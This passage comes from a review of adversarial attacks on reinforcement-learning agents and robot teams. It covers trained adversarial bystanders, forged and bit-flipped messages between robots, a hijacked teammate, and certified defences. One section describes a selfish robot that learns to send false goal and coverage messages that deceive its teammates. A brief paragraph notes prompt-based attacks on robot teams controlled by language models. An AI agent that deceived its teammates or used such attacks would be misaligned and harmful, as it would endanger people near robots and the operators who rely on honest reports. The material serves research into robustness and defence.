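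Such attacks matter for navigation because a delivery robot or self-driving car must account for whatever moves near it, so an outsider can influence its input without access to its sensors or software. The attacker would still have to practise in a simulator, since they could not run twenty million steps against a real fleet.

### A learning adversary on a grid

Nouwou Mindom, Nikanjam and colleagues (2021), in *On Assessing The Safety of Reinforcement Learning algorithms Using Formal Methods*, studied moving adversaries on a 6-by-6 grid. A single agent travels from the top left corner to the bottom right while an adversary tries to collide with it. The agent learns by Q-learning, using a table of how good each move is from each cell instead of a neural network. It receives 100 points for reaching the goal, −100 for a collision and −1 for any other step. An episode ends when the agent reaches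 the goal, when the two collide or after 100 steps.

Two of the adversaries patrol fixed routes beside the goal, one covering three cells and the other five. The third also uses Q-learning and earns 100 points for each collision. At episode 2,000, in results averaged over 50 runs, the agent collided with the learning adversary in 86% of episodes, with the three-cell patrol in 40% and with the five-cell patrol in 20%.

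These figures are for an agent that could not see the adversary. When the agent could observe the cells around it, the rates at the same point in training fell to about 40%, 7% and zero. Letting the learning adversary see its surroundings as well made little difference (39% against 41%), although results varied widely between runs.

The agent did not see the adversary, so the 86% does not measure the kind of deception found in the humanoid experiments, which depended on what the victim saw. The agent was also still learning during the attack, whereas the humanoid victims were fixed. The comparison does show that an adversary that adapts can be much more dangerous than one on a fixed route, so a developer who tested a robot only against patrols would have underestimated the risk.

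The defences could prevent collisions but still leave the agent short of its goal when time ran out, which matters for any robot with a deadline. One rule told the agent to take its second-best move whenever the best one would lead into the adversary. Collisions fell to nearly zero, but the agent's reward averaged about −100 per episode, the total for a hundred steps at −1 each, because it kept avoiding the adversary until time ran out. An extra reward based on distance to the goal worked better, with collisions in 5% of episodes. However, the researchers also used a model checker, a program that calculates probabilities from a model of the agent's behaviour, and found only a 10% chance of reaching the goal within 100 steps. That result fits poorly with the positive rewards the agent had been earning.

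### A bystander across the road

*Observed Adversaries in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Lim and Soh, 2022) describes an experiment in which the attacker could not touch or block the victim. A simulated robot has to carry two boxes to a cart while a simulated human walks about on the other side of a road that neither may cross. The robot's input includes the human's position, which is irrelevant to the task, as well as the positions of the robot, the boxes and the cart. These inputs are exact coordinates, so a faulty camera or image classifier cannot explain any failure by the robot.

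Lim and Soh trained five robots, identical except for the random seed, beside a human who chose every action at random. The robots scored close to the maximum of 6 points. The researchers then trained three adversarial humans against each robot, rewarding them for lowering its score. Against the most damaging adversary, the mean score fell by up to 126%. Scores can be negative because the robot loses 0.005 points at every step, or 2.5 over a full episode of 500 steps. A robot that picked up one box, for 1 point, and then stood still for the rest of a full episode would score −1.5, which is about a 126% drop from the original score. In a typical failure, the human loitered in a corner and the robot froze on its way to the second box.

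Lim and Soh begin their explanation with the first layer of the robot's network, which multiplies each input by a set of weights. If all the weights on the human's position were zero, the human could not affect the robot. They measured these weights during training and found that they never converged to zero. Later layers could in principle cancel the human's effect, but a robot trained only with humans in familiar places is not trained to do so elsewhere.

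As a simplified example of how this can go wrong, suppose the robot moves whenever 1 − 0.2h is positive, where h is the human's distance from their usual spot. If h never exceeds 3 in training, the value never falls below 0.4, so the robot always moves and nothing in training corrects the needless dependence on h. If a human then walks out to h = 6, the value drops to −0.2 and the robot stops.

Lim and Soh then trained robots beside a human who walked in one direction for 5 to 15 steps before turning, covering much more of the available space. The adversarial effect disappeared, with no mean score below 5.27 for any pairing of robot and adversary, although the weights on the human's position were still not zero. The researchers hypothesize that non-zero weights make the attack possible but not inevitable, and that the variety of positions seen in training seems to matter more. It is unclear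 from the paper whether they trained new adversaries against these robots, which would be a harder test than reusing the old ones.

Some adversaries also worked against robots they had not trained against. One trained against the fourth robot lowered the third robot's mean score by 6.05 points, and some did more damage to a new robot than the adversaries trained against it did. An attacker might therefore be able to train against a substitute for the target robot, but the evidence is limited. All five robots had the same network design, learning algorithm and training environment, and a competitor's robot would probably differ in all three.

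A path-finding robot has to avoid its neighbours, so it cannot protect itself by ignoring them. Training it on a wider range of behaviour is more realistic. *Stranger Danger! Identifying and Avoiding Unpredictable Pedestrians in RL-based Social Robot Navigation* (2024) trains robots to move through crowds that include pedestrians who depart from the standard model of walking, and to estimate how unpredictable each person is. In the most difficult cases, collisions fell by 82%, with similar travel times. Martinez-Baselga, Sebastián and colleagues (2024) instead designed a method by hand, *AVOCADO*, which adjusts to how cooperative each neighbour appears to be, and tested it on real robots in crowded spaces. Neither result shows that the robots would withstand an adversarial policy, because an uncooperative pedestrian is an easier opponent than one trained to find the robot's weaknesses.

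### Neutral agents in open systems

Peng, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *Neutral Agent-based Adversarial Policy Learning against Deep Reinforcement Learning*, extended the idea of a harmful bystander to open systems, which several parties share and anyone may enter. On a motorway, for example, one company's cars may be merging while other people's cars go straight on or overtake. The attacker adds neutral agents that take no direct part in the victims' task. They do not control the environment or the victims, or know the victims' networks or rewards. Peng and colleagues suggest that a company might use such an attack to make a rival's cars crash.

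The attackers see only their own surroundings while they act, but learn at the end of each training episode how the victims fared, so it is hard to tell which of their moves harmed the victims. Peng and colleagues therefore trained a second network, with a memory of earlier observations, to estimate a reward for every step. Training minimises (R − Σ m(t))², where m(t) is the estimate at step t and R is the value of the final result, so that the estimates add up to R. The attackers can learn from these estimates, using QMIX, without waiting for the end of an episode.

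The tests used battles in the strategy game StarCraft II and a simple driving simulator called Highway-env.

| Task | Victims' success without attack | Under attack |
|---|---|---|
| One soldier against one | 100% | 4% |
| One large unit against 30 small ones | 100% | 10% |
| Eight soldiers against eight | 95% | 8% |
| Mixed team of ten against ten | 96% | 0% |
| Three cars on a motorway | 100% | 12% |
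| One car at an intersection | 72% | 28% |

In StarCraft, the neutral units did no direct harm to the victims' forces, and the victims had trained beside neutral units that moved at random, so their presence alone was not new. But Peng and colleagues did not repeat the masking test, so their results do not show whether the neutral units confused the victims or just got in their way. The driving results are even harder to interpret, because three attacking cars shared the intersection with a single victim and could have blocked it.

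The defences again worked best against attackers that the victims had already faced. Further training on one StarCraft map raised the victims' success under attack from zero to 80%, but lowered their success without an attack from 95% to 35%. PATROL, a method built for two-player games, kept success in the one-against-one battle at 82% under attack. That fell to 38% when the researchers changed the number of attackers and retrained the attackers. CAMP, designed to withstand noise in observations, raised success only from 4% to 6% in the same battle, but from 28% to 44% at the intersection. Peng and colleagues conclude that existing techniques cannot practically stop the attack, though they tried only these few on a handful of tasks.

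Srinivasan, Paras and Bera (2025), in *Adversarial Agent Behavior Learning in Autonomous Driving Using Deep Reinforcement Learning*, used the same driving simulator but let the attacker collide with the victim. The attacking car earns 1 point if only the victim crashes and 0.5 if both do, and loses 1 if it crashes alone, so it gains more by tricking the victim into hitting something else than by ramming it. The victim had learned to drive among rule-following cars and earned less reward among the attackers. Further training among them helped it last longer and earn more, but the researchers report no test against new attackers.

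### From games to robot traffic

The humanoid results are strong evidence about learned policies, but failure is harder to interpret in robot traffic than in a zero-sum game. A runner that falls over in front of an opponent lying on the floor has plainly made a mistake, whereas a robot that arrives late because an outsider parked in a doorway may have done everything right. Gleave and colleagues chose zero-sum games partly for this reason, noting that in driving even the best possible policy may be exploitable. Researchers who want to show that an outsider has misled a robot in traffic would need to compare the attack with a plain obstacle in the same place, or hide the outsider from the victim's input as in the masking test.

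The amount of the victim's input that an attacker controls may also matter. The humanoid attacker controlled 24 of the numbers its victim observed. In a version of sumo with four-legged robots, the attacker controlled 15 and won much less often. On a path-finding grid like POGEMA's, another robot appears as a single marked cell, which gives an attacker fewer ways to produce a strange observation. But a small input doesn't guarantee safety, since Lim and Soh's bystander needed only two coordinates. Robots with a shared policy meet many arrangements of neighbours during training, which should help if variety protects them, but they also share any weakness an outsider finds.

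None of these experiments with learned policies shows an outsider's trick spreading through a path-finding team. The closest evidence comes from drones that follow hand-written rules. In *SWARMFLAWFINDER*, Jung, Ahad and colleagues built a program that flies attack drones near a simulated swarm and varies their positions and behaviour in search of failures. The program compares the swarm's flight with altered runs of the same mission to see which drones an attacker affects. The attackers are not allowed to ram a drone or block the destination. A mission counts as failed if it takes more than about twice its usual time, or if a drone in the swarm hits an obstacle or another member.

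The program found 42 flaws in four swarm algorithms, each controlling 4 to 15 drones, and the developers confirmed them all. Some exist only because the drones work together. In one algorithm, drones swerved so sharply to avoid an outsider that they hit their teammates. Another algorithm pulled a separated drone back towards the group so strongly that it flew into a wall. The same algorithm tracked the swarm's progress by the average position of its members, so one drone could fall far behind without the others waiting, until the whole swarm got stuck. Earlier, *Adversarial Impacts on Autonomous Decentralized Lightweight Swarms* (2020) reported that adversarial agents could open large gaps in a ring of robots around a target. A denser ring would be harder to open, but its members might collide more often.

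Jung and colleagues could often repair a flaw by changing a few lines of code. They fixed the straggler problem with two lines that make the leader wait. Fixes for two other flaws in that algorithm conflicted until the researchers adjusted the fixes' settings by hand. A learned policy has no separate line of code for waiting or swerving, so its developers would have to retrain it and then check that the repair had not damaged something else. Most of this swarm research was done in simulation, although *Toward Robust Swarm Algorithms via Precise Causal Analysis* (2024), a doctoral thesis that uses the same method of measuring an attacker's influence, also includes experiments with physical drones.

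## False messages between robots, 2020 to 2026

A robot that exchanges messages with its teammates can learn about traffic it cannot see, such as a cart coming round the next corner. In adversarial communication, an attacker forges or alters such messages so that the robots receiving them act badly. The attacker needs access to the team's network but does not have to move around in front of the victim, as the outsiders in the humanoid and driving experiments did.

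### A selfish robot on the network

Blumenkamp and Prorok (2020), in *The Emergence of Adversarial Communication in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, showed that a robot can learn to send false messages without being trained to deceive. They trained a team of simulated robots to cooperate by radio, then replaced one of them with a robot that learned only from its own reward.

The robots communicated through a graph neural network, so each one combined its neighbours' messages and passed the result on. For the whole team, the combined result is

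X′ = XH₀ + SXH₁ + S²XH₂ + … + SᴷXH_K.

X is a table with one row for each robot's message. S is a table with a 1 for each pair of robots within communication range and a 0 for every other pair. Multiplying X by S gives each robot the sum of its neighbours' messages. Multiplying by S again gives it the sum of its neighbours' sums, which contains messages from two links away. The tables H₀, H₁ and so on hold learned weights for information from each distance.

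For example, suppose robots A, B and C stand in a line and only adjacent robots are in range. A sends the number 2, B sends 1 and C sends 5. On the first hop, B receives 2 + 5 = 7. On the second hop, B passes this total to A, so C's number affects what A receives even though C is out of A's range. If C sent 50 instead of 5, A would receive 52. B would pass on the false total without doing anything wrong, and A could not tell from the total which robot was responsible.

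In the usual form of this network, all robots share the same weights, so no robot can communicate differently from the rest. Blumenkamp and Prorok gave the selfish robot weights of its own. They then kept the teammates' networks fixed and adjusted only the selfish robot's parameters, θₙ, in the direction

g = E[ Σⱼ ∇ log πⱼ(aⱼ | z) · Aₙ ],

where the gradient ∇ is taken with respect to θₙ. Aₙ is the selfish robot's advantage, which measures how much better it did than expected. The term πⱼ(aⱼ | z) is the probability that robot j takes action aⱼ, given the robots' observations z. The sum runs over every robot in the team because a teammate's action depends partly on the messages it receives. If a teammate moves out of a passage and the selfish robot gains from this, training shifts the selfish robot's messages towards numbers that make the teammate more likely to move. The calculation runs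 through the teammates' networks, so the method is white-box.

### What the false messages cost

In the path-planning task, 16 robots move on a 12-by-12 grid with obstacles arranged as in a warehouse. Each robot sees nearby obstacles and its own goal but not the other robots, so it depends on messages to find out where they are. It earns 1 point for every step it spends on its goal, and an episode lasts 50 steps, so its return cannot exceed 50.

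The other two tasks use six robots on a 24-by-24 grid, and a robot earns a point for entering a cell that no robot has visited. In split coverage, the robots start in the left half of the map, and only cells in the right half count. The table gives the average return per robot over 100 episodes.

| | Coverage | Split coverage | Path planning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperative team with messages | 67.1 | 52.9 | 29.1 |
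| Cooperative team without messages | 63.2 | 38.9 | 22.4 |
| Teammates of a selfish robot that cannot communicate | 58.6 | 47.5 | 28.0 |
| Teammates of a selfish robot that can communicate | 45.6 | 34.8 | 8.9 |
| The same teammates after retraining | 60.8 | 50.8 | 27.1 |
| Selfish robot that cannot communicate | 45.5 | 27.6 | 17.8 |
| Selfish robot that can communicate | 103.7 | 90.9 | 37.7 |
| The same selfish robot after the team retrained | 32.9 | 10.4 | 5.6 |

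A selfish robot can also get in its teammates' way, so comparing it with a silent one shows how much harm its messages do. In path planning, a silent selfish robot lowered its teammates' average return only from 29.1 to 28.0, but one that could send messages lowered it to 8.9. Nearly all the damage therefore came from the messages. The return of 8.9 was also much lower than the 22.4 scored by a team that had never had radios.

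The messages raised the selfish robot's return from 17.8 to 37.7, a gain of about 20 steps on its goal. Its fifteen teammates lost about 19 steps each, nearly 290 in total, or about fourteen for each step the selfish robot gained. The exact ratio is uncertain because the selfish robot's return when silent varied widely between episodes, with a standard deviation of 19.8.

### Reading the messages

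The team's return could drop because the selfish robot sent false messages, noise, or accurate information in a form its teammates could not use. To test whether the messages were false, Blumenkamp and Prorok trained an interpreter, a separate network that reconstructs the observation behind a message. They trained it on 50,000 samples from the cooperative robots, each pairing a message with the true observation.

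In the path-planning task, the interpreter recovered the goal location in each robot's messages. The cooperative robots sent their real goals, but the selfish robot sent a false one. In the coverage tasks, the selfish robot misreported which cells it had visited.

The interpreter's reading of the selfish robot's messages is a reasonable guide to how they affected the teammates, because the interpreter and the teammates had both learned only the cooperative robots' code. The interpreter's errors could still mean only that the selfish robot used another code. Blumenkamp and Prorok also trained an interpreter on the combined messages inside the teammates' networks, to recover each robot's estimate of which cells the team had covered. These estimates became wrong when the selfish robot communicated. This is stronger evidence of deception than the messages alone, although the researchers reported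 it only for coverage.

An operator could use an interpreter to check messages in a real team, but only with a trusted record of what each sender observed. Without that record, the interpreter can show what a message means but not whether it is true.

### Competition and retraining

The selfish robot sent false messages only when it competed with the others for something. In a further experiment, Blumenkamp and Prorok put it in one half of a divided map and its teammates in the other, with the radio links intact. It could not gain by misleading them, and the returns were the same whether or not it could communicate. When it shared its teammates' half, its communication affected the returns again.

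Robots in a crowded warehouse nearly always compete, because two of them cannot use the same cell at once. The experiment also concerns a selfish robot, whereas an attacker who wants the team to fail has a reason to send false messages even when the robots have nothing to compete for.

Retraining the team with the selfish robot present undid most of the damage. In path planning, the teammates' return recovered to 27.1, while the selfish robot's fell to 5.6, well below its return when it could not communicate. The humanoid victims in the experiments by Gleave, Dennis and colleagues also recovered when they trained against a known attacker, but new attackers then beat them. Blumenkamp and Prorok left the case in which both sides keep learning to future work, so their result does not show that the retrained team could resist new false messages.

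### Altering messages in transit

An attacker without a robot in the team may still be able to intercept the team's messages. Wu, Ye and colleagues designed a black-box attack for this case in *Hijacking Robot Teams Through Adversarial Communication* (2023). The attacker never sees the team's rewards and does not experiment on the team during training, because the robots' odd behaviour might reveal the attack.

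The attacker needs a large record of what the robots observed, sent and did. Wu and colleagues suggest that malware or an insecure network could supply it, and that an attacker could learn roughly what a robot observes by following it. They use this record to train a surrogate for each victim, a network that imitates how the robot chooses an action based on its observation and incoming messages. They add copies of the data with a little random noise so that the surrogate also responds realistically to inputs close to the recorded ones.

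The attacker then needs a measure of success. Wu and colleagues assume that the robots are competent, so that their usual actions are good ones, and reward the attacker for situations in which the robots act unusually:

R = −(1/N) Σⱼ log πⱼ(aⱼ | vⱼ, mⱼ).

Here πⱼ is the surrogate for robot j, and vⱼ and mⱼ are the robot's observation and incoming messages. The reward is about 0.1 if the surrogates give every robot's action a probability of 0.9, and about 3 if they give every action a probability of 0.05. A second network, the critic, estimates the total of these rewards over the following steps, so the attacker can accept a small effect now for a larger one later.

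Each message has 16 bits. The attacking network produces a value δ for each bit, where 1 flips the bit and 0 leaves it unchanged. The altered bit is δ(1 − m) + (1 − δ)m, where m is the original. For example, the bits 1011 with δ = 0010 become 1001. The formula also works for values of δ between 0 and 1, so the training algorithm can calculate how a small change in δ would affect the surrogates' actions and the critic's estimate.

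The attacker learns to maximise the critic's estimate minus a penalty on the number of flipped bits, which favours changes that are harder to notice. Wu and colleagues also tried a network that generated the replacement message directly, but it did a poor job of balancing damage against the number of changes. In the two pursuit games described below, it altered 38.7% and 65% of the bits, while the flipping method altered 7.5% and 28.3%.

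### How much better than random noise

Wu and colleagues tested the attack on three tasks, in which robots try to touch a target:

- In predator-capture-prey, some robots can see the prey and others, which cannot see any other robot, have to catch it. Each of these blind robots receives messages from three observers.
- In partially observable predator-prey, every robot can see the prey when it is close and can tell the others where it is.
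- In speaker-listener, one robot knows which of three coloured goals is the right one, and another has to drive there.

Compared with flipping the same number of bits at random, the learned attack lowered the victims' reward by 465% in simulation and by an average of 201% across the three tasks on physical robots. Neither figure is measured against an undisturbed team. A reduction can exceed 100% because rewards can be negative, and a small change can produce a large percentage when the baseline reward is close to zero.

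The physical tests used the Robotarium, a laboratory of small wheeled robots that researchers can operate remotely. The laboratory forbids collisions, so Wu and colleagues recorded the robots' positions and counted a contact whenever circles drawn around a robot and its target overlapped. In speaker-listener, the average contact score was 0.34 under random flipping and zero under the learned attack, which sent the listener to the wrong colour. In predator-capture-prey, the averages were 0.29 under random flipping and 0.05 under the learned attack. These averages come from only three episodes, but they show that the attack can carry over from surrogates in a computer to moving robots.

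In partially observable predator-prey, randomly flipping message bits had almost no effect, however many bits the attacker changed, because the robots could also use their own sensors. The learned attack, which chose messages to mislead the robots' networks, still worked, and robots ignored prey that they could see. An operator who tests a team only with radio interference may therefore overestimate how safe it is.

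The attack became weaker as the penalty made it flip fewer bits, and its advantage over random flipping shrank. It also depends on how well the surrogates imitate the real robots, and the team might notice someone collecting the necessary data. Wu and colleagues tested no defence, but they suggest adding a parity bit, which records whether the number of 1s in a message is odd or even. This would expose a single flipped bit but not two flipped together, and an attacker who could also rewrite the parity bit would avoid detection.

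### Deciding from subsets of the messages

Sun, Zheng and colleagues (2022) point out in *Certifiably Robust Policy Learning against Adversarial Communication in Multi-agent Systems* that an attacker can get around even advanced encryption by hacking a robot and changing its messages before it sends them. Earlier defences tried to recognise false messages. One used a probabilistic model to estimate whether each teammate was truthful, and another used one network to find a suspicious message and a second to reconstruct it. Neither was guaranteed to work against an attacker who adapts to it.

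Sun and colleagues aim for certified robustness, a proof that a stated attack cannot change a policy's action or return by more than a stated amount. In their threat model, a robot in a team of N receives N − 1 messages, and the attacker can replace C of them with anything. The robot does not know which messages are false. The proof holds however the attacker chooses the false messages, even if the attacker has full knowledge of the robot's network.

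During training, the robot learns to act on k randomly chosen messages instead of all of them. After training, it runs the same network on every subset of k messages and gets one suggested action from each. If it has a fixed set of possible actions, it takes the one suggested most often. If its actions are continuous quantities such as speed or acceleration, it takes the median suggestion for each number that makes up the action.

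The median works because extreme values cannot move it far unless there are enough of them. Suppose a robot receives five messages and calculates a speed from each one separately. Three honest messages give 0.4, 0.5 and 0.6 metres per second, and two false ones each give 3.0. The median is 0.6, which is within the honest range. If the attacker also falsifies the message that gave 0.6 so that it gives 3.0, the median becomes 3.0, the speed the attacker chose.

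The guarantee for the median therefore requires more than half of the subsets to be clean, meaning that they contain no false message. The number of clean subsets is the number of ways to choose k messages from the N − 1 − C honest ones, so the condition is

C(N − 1 − C, k) > ½ C(N − 1, k),

where C(n, k), with two numbers in brackets, stands for the number of ways to choose k items from n. With k = 1, this becomes N − 1 − C > (N − 1)/2, or C < (N − 1)/2, so the honest messages must be a majority. Larger subsets make the condition stricter, since a single false message contaminates every subset that contains it.

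A team of ten shows the effect. Each robot receives nine messages, from which it can form 36 pairs.

| False messages | Honest messages out of 9 | Clean pairs out of 36 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8 | 28 |
| 2 | 7 | 21 |
| 3 | 6 | 15 |
| 4 | 5 | 10 |
| 5 | 4 | 6 |
| 9 | 0 | 0 |

A robot that uses pairs of messages needs at least 19 pairs with no false message, so the guarantee covers up to two false messages. A robot that uses single messages needs at least five honest ones, so it can withstand up to four false ones. Neither version has a guarantee against five false messages. A better counting method would not help, because four honest messages that agree look no more trustworthy than five false ones that agree.

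For voting, the guarantee also requires the winning action to have enough votes. With two false messages, 36 − 21 = 15 of the pairs are contaminated, and in the worst case all 15 vote for the same harmful action. An action with at least 16 votes must therefore have the vote of at least one clean pair. If the honest messages suggest several different actions, the winner may get fewer than 16 votes, and the guarantee then does not apply at that step. The robot can check this by counting the votes at each step.

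An interceptor like the one in Wu and colleagues' attack can alter every message. This leaves no clean subsets, as in the last row of the table, so the votes and the median come entirely from false information. In speaker-listener, the listener receives only one message, so the condition C < ½ holds only if that message is true. In predator-capture-prey, each blind robot receives three messages and could tolerate one false message, but the attacker can change all three.

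Relaying messages over several hops causes a related problem. In the example with robots A, B and C, a false number from C made B's next message false as well. A robot applying this defence to such totals would have to count every contaminated message it received, not just the dishonest robots. One dishonest robot with many neighbours could then exceed the limit. Sun and colleagues' main analysis assumes that each robot sends its message directly to every other robot.

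### What the guarantee is worth

The proof for voting covers the robot's return as well as its next action. If the voting condition holds at every step, the robot's return under attack is at least as high as the same network's return in its worst run with random clean subsets. This guarantee is useful only if the network performs well on any small subset of messages. Smaller subsets tolerate more false messages but give the robot less information, so it may do worse when nobody is attacking. Sun and colleagues recommend the largest subset size, k, that meets the condition for the number of false messages the operator expects.

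With continuous actions, the proof guarantees only that each number in the chosen action lies between the lowest and highest values produced by clean subsets of messages. Sun and colleagues give the example of a car that is safe at 40 or 50 miles per hour and therefore also at 45. But if some honest messages lead a robot to steer left around an obstacle and others lead it to steer right, the middle course goes straight into the obstacle. Sun and colleagues acknowledge that an action within the range may be unsafe in extreme cases.

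They also give an upper limit on the return a robot with continuous actions can lose, (ε_R + γV_max ε_P)/(1 − γ). Here ε_R is the largest difference in immediate reward between two actions in the honest range, and ε_P measures how far the probabilities of the next state can differ between them. V_max is the largest possible return in absolute value, and γ is the discount factor for later rewards. The limit is low only if the actions have nearly the same consequences. In a simulator without randomness, even two slightly different speeds always lead to different positions, which gives ε_P its maximum value of 2. With a typical γ of 0.95, the limit is then larger than any loss the robot could suffer.

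The experiments were more encouraging. In one task, nine agents searched for food of their own colour and told each other where they had seen it. In another, ten distributors managed stocks of three products and shared information about demand. Sun and colleagues used pairs of messages, which guaranteed protection against two false ones. They trained attackers to minimise the victim's reward and tried simpler attacks, such as random messages.

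With one or two false messages, the defended agents earned about as much as they did without an attack. With three, which is more than the guarantee covers, they still did better than undefended agents. The undefended agents sometimes did worse than agents that had never communicated. Sun and colleagues also used learned messages in a task where nine agents each saw small parts of a handwritten digit and identified it together. Performance stayed high even with six random false messages, because random messages are much less harmful than the worst case the proof must cover.

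In Sun and colleagues' experiments, adversarial training, in which an agent trains while an attacker also learns, did no better than ordinary training. They suggest that their agents struggled because any of the many senders might be false and because the attacker could change messages by a large amount. Retraining worked for Blumenkamp and Prorok, but their team had to adapt to only one selfish robot.

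For a team of ten, checking all the pairs takes 36 runs of the network at every step. In larger teams, the robot can check a random sample of subsets instead, but the guarantee then becomes probabilistic. In the food task, using even a single random pair gave much better results under attack than using no defence.

The same idea can help identify a dishonest sender. Sun and colleagues calculated the action that each message would produce alone and measured how far that action was from the median. Over twenty episodes with two hacked agents and six honest ones, the hacked agents' messages produced actions that were clearly farther from the median. This method has no guarantee, and an attacker who knew about it could try to stay closer to the median.

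None of these tasks tests the defence on robots that have to share space. In the food and stock tasks, one agent's actions do not affect another's, so protecting one victim at a time is enough. In a narrow corridor, two robots could each choose an action supported by honest messages and still block each other.

### Finding the most sensitive message

*Finding the Weakest Link* (Standen, Kim and Szabo, 2026) presents a white-box attack for attackers who can alter only a few messages. The attacker calculates how sensitive each robot is to the messages it receives, then uses the results to choose the message, the victim and the time step. The attack changes the messages to one robot at a time.

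The method begins with a loss L, a number that describes the effect the attacker wants on the victim's choice of action. For each number in each incoming message, the attacker calculates how much a small change would alter L. The sensitivity of robot i to the message from robot j is the sum of these effects, without their signs:

P(i, j) = Σ_d |∂L/∂m_d|,

where m_d is the number in position d of the message.

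Suppose a robot receives three messages of two numbers each, with effect sizes of 0.2 and 0.1 for the first message, 1.5 and 0.9 for the second, and 0.4 and 0 for the third. The totals are 0.3, 2.4 and 0.4, so an attacker who can change one message chooses the second. If no message to any other robot has a total above 2.4, the attacker targets this robot. The attacker also sets a threshold for this total. With a threshold of 2, they attack at this step, and with a threshold of 3, they wait.

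The choice of loss matters because changing a robot's action does not always hurt the team. Suppose a robot rates going forward at 10, left at 9.9, right at 7 and back at 2. The usual loss rewards the attacker for any change of action, so the robot may go left and arrive almost as quickly. Standen and colleagues propose a maximum loss, which aims for the action the robot rates worst, here going back. They also propose a weighted loss, which weights each action by how much worse it is than the best one. In the example, left gets about 1% of the weight, right 27% and back 72%. Pushing the robot into its worst action is harder than pushing it into just a different one, and the weighted loss is a compromise between the two aims.

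After choosing a message, the attacker changes it in 20 small steps, each in the direction that most improves the loss. The altered message must stay within a distance of 1 of the original.

### Results at the junction

Standen and colleagues tested the attack on a navigation game, two pursuit games and two traffic junction games. In the traffic games, cars follow fixed routes that cross, and each car can only stop or go. The larger version has four intersections and up to 20 cars. The cars either shared their observations directly or used RIAL, an algorithm that learns which of a few fixed signals to send. These tests used four signals, each made up of two numbers.

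The table shows the average number of collisions per episode in the larger traffic game, with columns for the approximate share of steps at which the attacker interfered. The last two attacks in each group are older methods that choose when and whom to attack based on the robot's ratings of its possible actions.

| Messages and attack | 25% of steps | 50% | 75% |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Shared observations** (0.14 without attack) | | | |
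| Sensitivity, weighted loss | 13.55 | 17.29 | 15.29 |
| Sensitivity, maximum loss | 11.94 | 18.03 | 14.06 |
| Difference between best and worst rating | 8.08 | 15.23 | 22.00 |
| Ratio of best to worst rating | 0.17 | 0.16 | 0.17 |
| **RIAL** (0.16 without attack) | | | |
| Sensitivity, weighted loss | 0.16 | 0.17 | 0.19 |
| Sensitivity, maximum loss | 0.15 | 0.11 | 0.13 |
| Difference between best and worst rating | 0.11 | 0.17 | 0.15 |
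| Ratio of best to worst rating | 0.28 | 0.41 | 0.67 |

When cars shared observations, changing the messages to one car at a time raised collisions at a junction from almost none to more than ten per episode. The new attacks did the most damage of any method when they interfered at up to half of the steps, but an older method did more at the highest rate.

The ratio method changed the victim's action at every attacked step but caused almost no extra collisions. By that first measure alone, it would count as a complete success. The other attacks changed almost as many actions but caused many times more collisions, so the attacker's choice of car, timing and aim mattered far more than the number of changed actions.

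In the larger traffic game, the choice of loss mattered more than the choice of message. The maximum loss worked about as well on randomly chosen messages as on the most sensitive ones, while the usual loss did little even on the most sensitive ones. The choice of message mattered more in the pursuit game that allowed diagonal moves. There, attacking at half of the steps with the weighted loss cut the team's reward from 35.6 to 24.4 with random messages and to 21.7 with the most sensitive ones.

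The new method did the most damage in half of the thirty combinations of game, message type and attack rate. In those cases, Standen and colleagues report a mean improvement of 42% over the older attacks.

Teams that used RIAL were much harder to disrupt. In the larger traffic game, the sensitivity attacks hardly ever changed a car's action. This may be partly because the attacker could change a message by at most 1. The numbers in a RIAL signal are 1 or −1, so turning one valid signal into another requires a change of at least 2. An attacker who could swap one valid signal for another, as Wu and colleagues did by flipping bits, might be much more successful, so the results don't show that learned messages are safer in general.

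Some attacks helped the team. In the navigation game with shared observations, the undisturbed team earned 1.56, but it earned about 2 under several of the attacks when they interfered at a quarter of the steps. The attack uses the robot's own ratings to identify bad actions, and these robots had not learned to rate their actions accurately. Standen and colleagues acknowledge that this undermines their assumption of a well-trained team. A small or negative effect in such a test may therefore reflect a poor policy as much as a robust one.

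More recent work studies robots that exchange messages in ordinary language. *When Coordination Becomes a Threat* (2026) examines attacks on communication in robot teams controlled by large language models. It distinguishes between attackers who send prompts from outside the team and those with privileged access inside it.

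## One compromised teammate, 2022 to 2026

An attacker who controls one robot in a team can mislead the others through its movements, without sending false messages. The other robots see where it goes and adjust their own movements, because doing so earned them a higher reward in training. A hijacked robot in a centrally planned fleet has to hide its departure from the plan, but a compromised robot in a team with learned policies can act openly because there is no plan to depart from.

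Most of the evidence comes from computer games, chiefly battles in StarCraft II. Only one of the attacks below ran on physical robots.

### Four ways to misuse one agent

In *Weaponizing Actions in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2022), Liu, McCalmon and colleagues took over one agent in small trained teams and measured how much reward the team lost. Some teams had learned with QMIX and others with MADDPG, which gives each agent a critic that takes every agent's observations and actions as input during training. Liu and colleagues argue that agents trained with either algorithm cannot tell whether a teammate is behaving normally.

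They tried four strategies, which depend on different information:

- In the randomly timed attack, the agent acts at random during a chosen share of the time steps. The attacker only needs control of that agent's actions.
- In the strategically timed attack, the agent misbehaves when its original policy strongly prefers one action. The attacker needs that policy's action probabilities.
- In the counterfactual attack, the agent learns the moves that most change what its teammates do next. The attacker needs the teammates' policies and a model of how the environment responds to actions.
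- In the zero-sum attack, the agent learns to minimise the team's reward. The attacker needs the reward function and the teammates' policies to practise against.

For the strategic timing, the attacker calculates c(s) = max π(s, a) − min π(s, a), the gap between the probabilities of the most and least likely actions in state s. If the agent would go forward with probability 0.9 and left or right with probability 0.05 each, c is 0.85. If the probabilities are 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3, c is 0.1. With a threshold of 0.5, the attacker interferes only in the first case, where the choice of action seems to matter.

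At each step of the counterfactual attack, the attacker compares the probabilities of the teammates' actions after the agent's normal move with those after a false one. Its reward is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence between the two, which measures how far one set of probabilities is from another.

Liu and colleagues ran all four strategies with two levels of access. A white-box attacker can use the reward function, every agent's policy and the true model of the environment. A black-box attacker must first watch the team and record states and actions. It then infers a reward function that would explain the team's behaviour, and trains copies of the agents' policies and a model of the environment.

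The reported loss of 33% to 89.6% in team reward comes from the strategically timed attack, with the agent misbehaving at every step.

| Task | Algorithm | Loss, white-box | Loss, black-box |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three agents spread out over three landmarks | MADDPG | 33.1% | 33.0% |
| Two agents hide from an opponent which landmark is the target | MADDPG | 86.6% | 85% |
| Three marines fight three others in StarCraft | QMIX | 84% | 89.6% |

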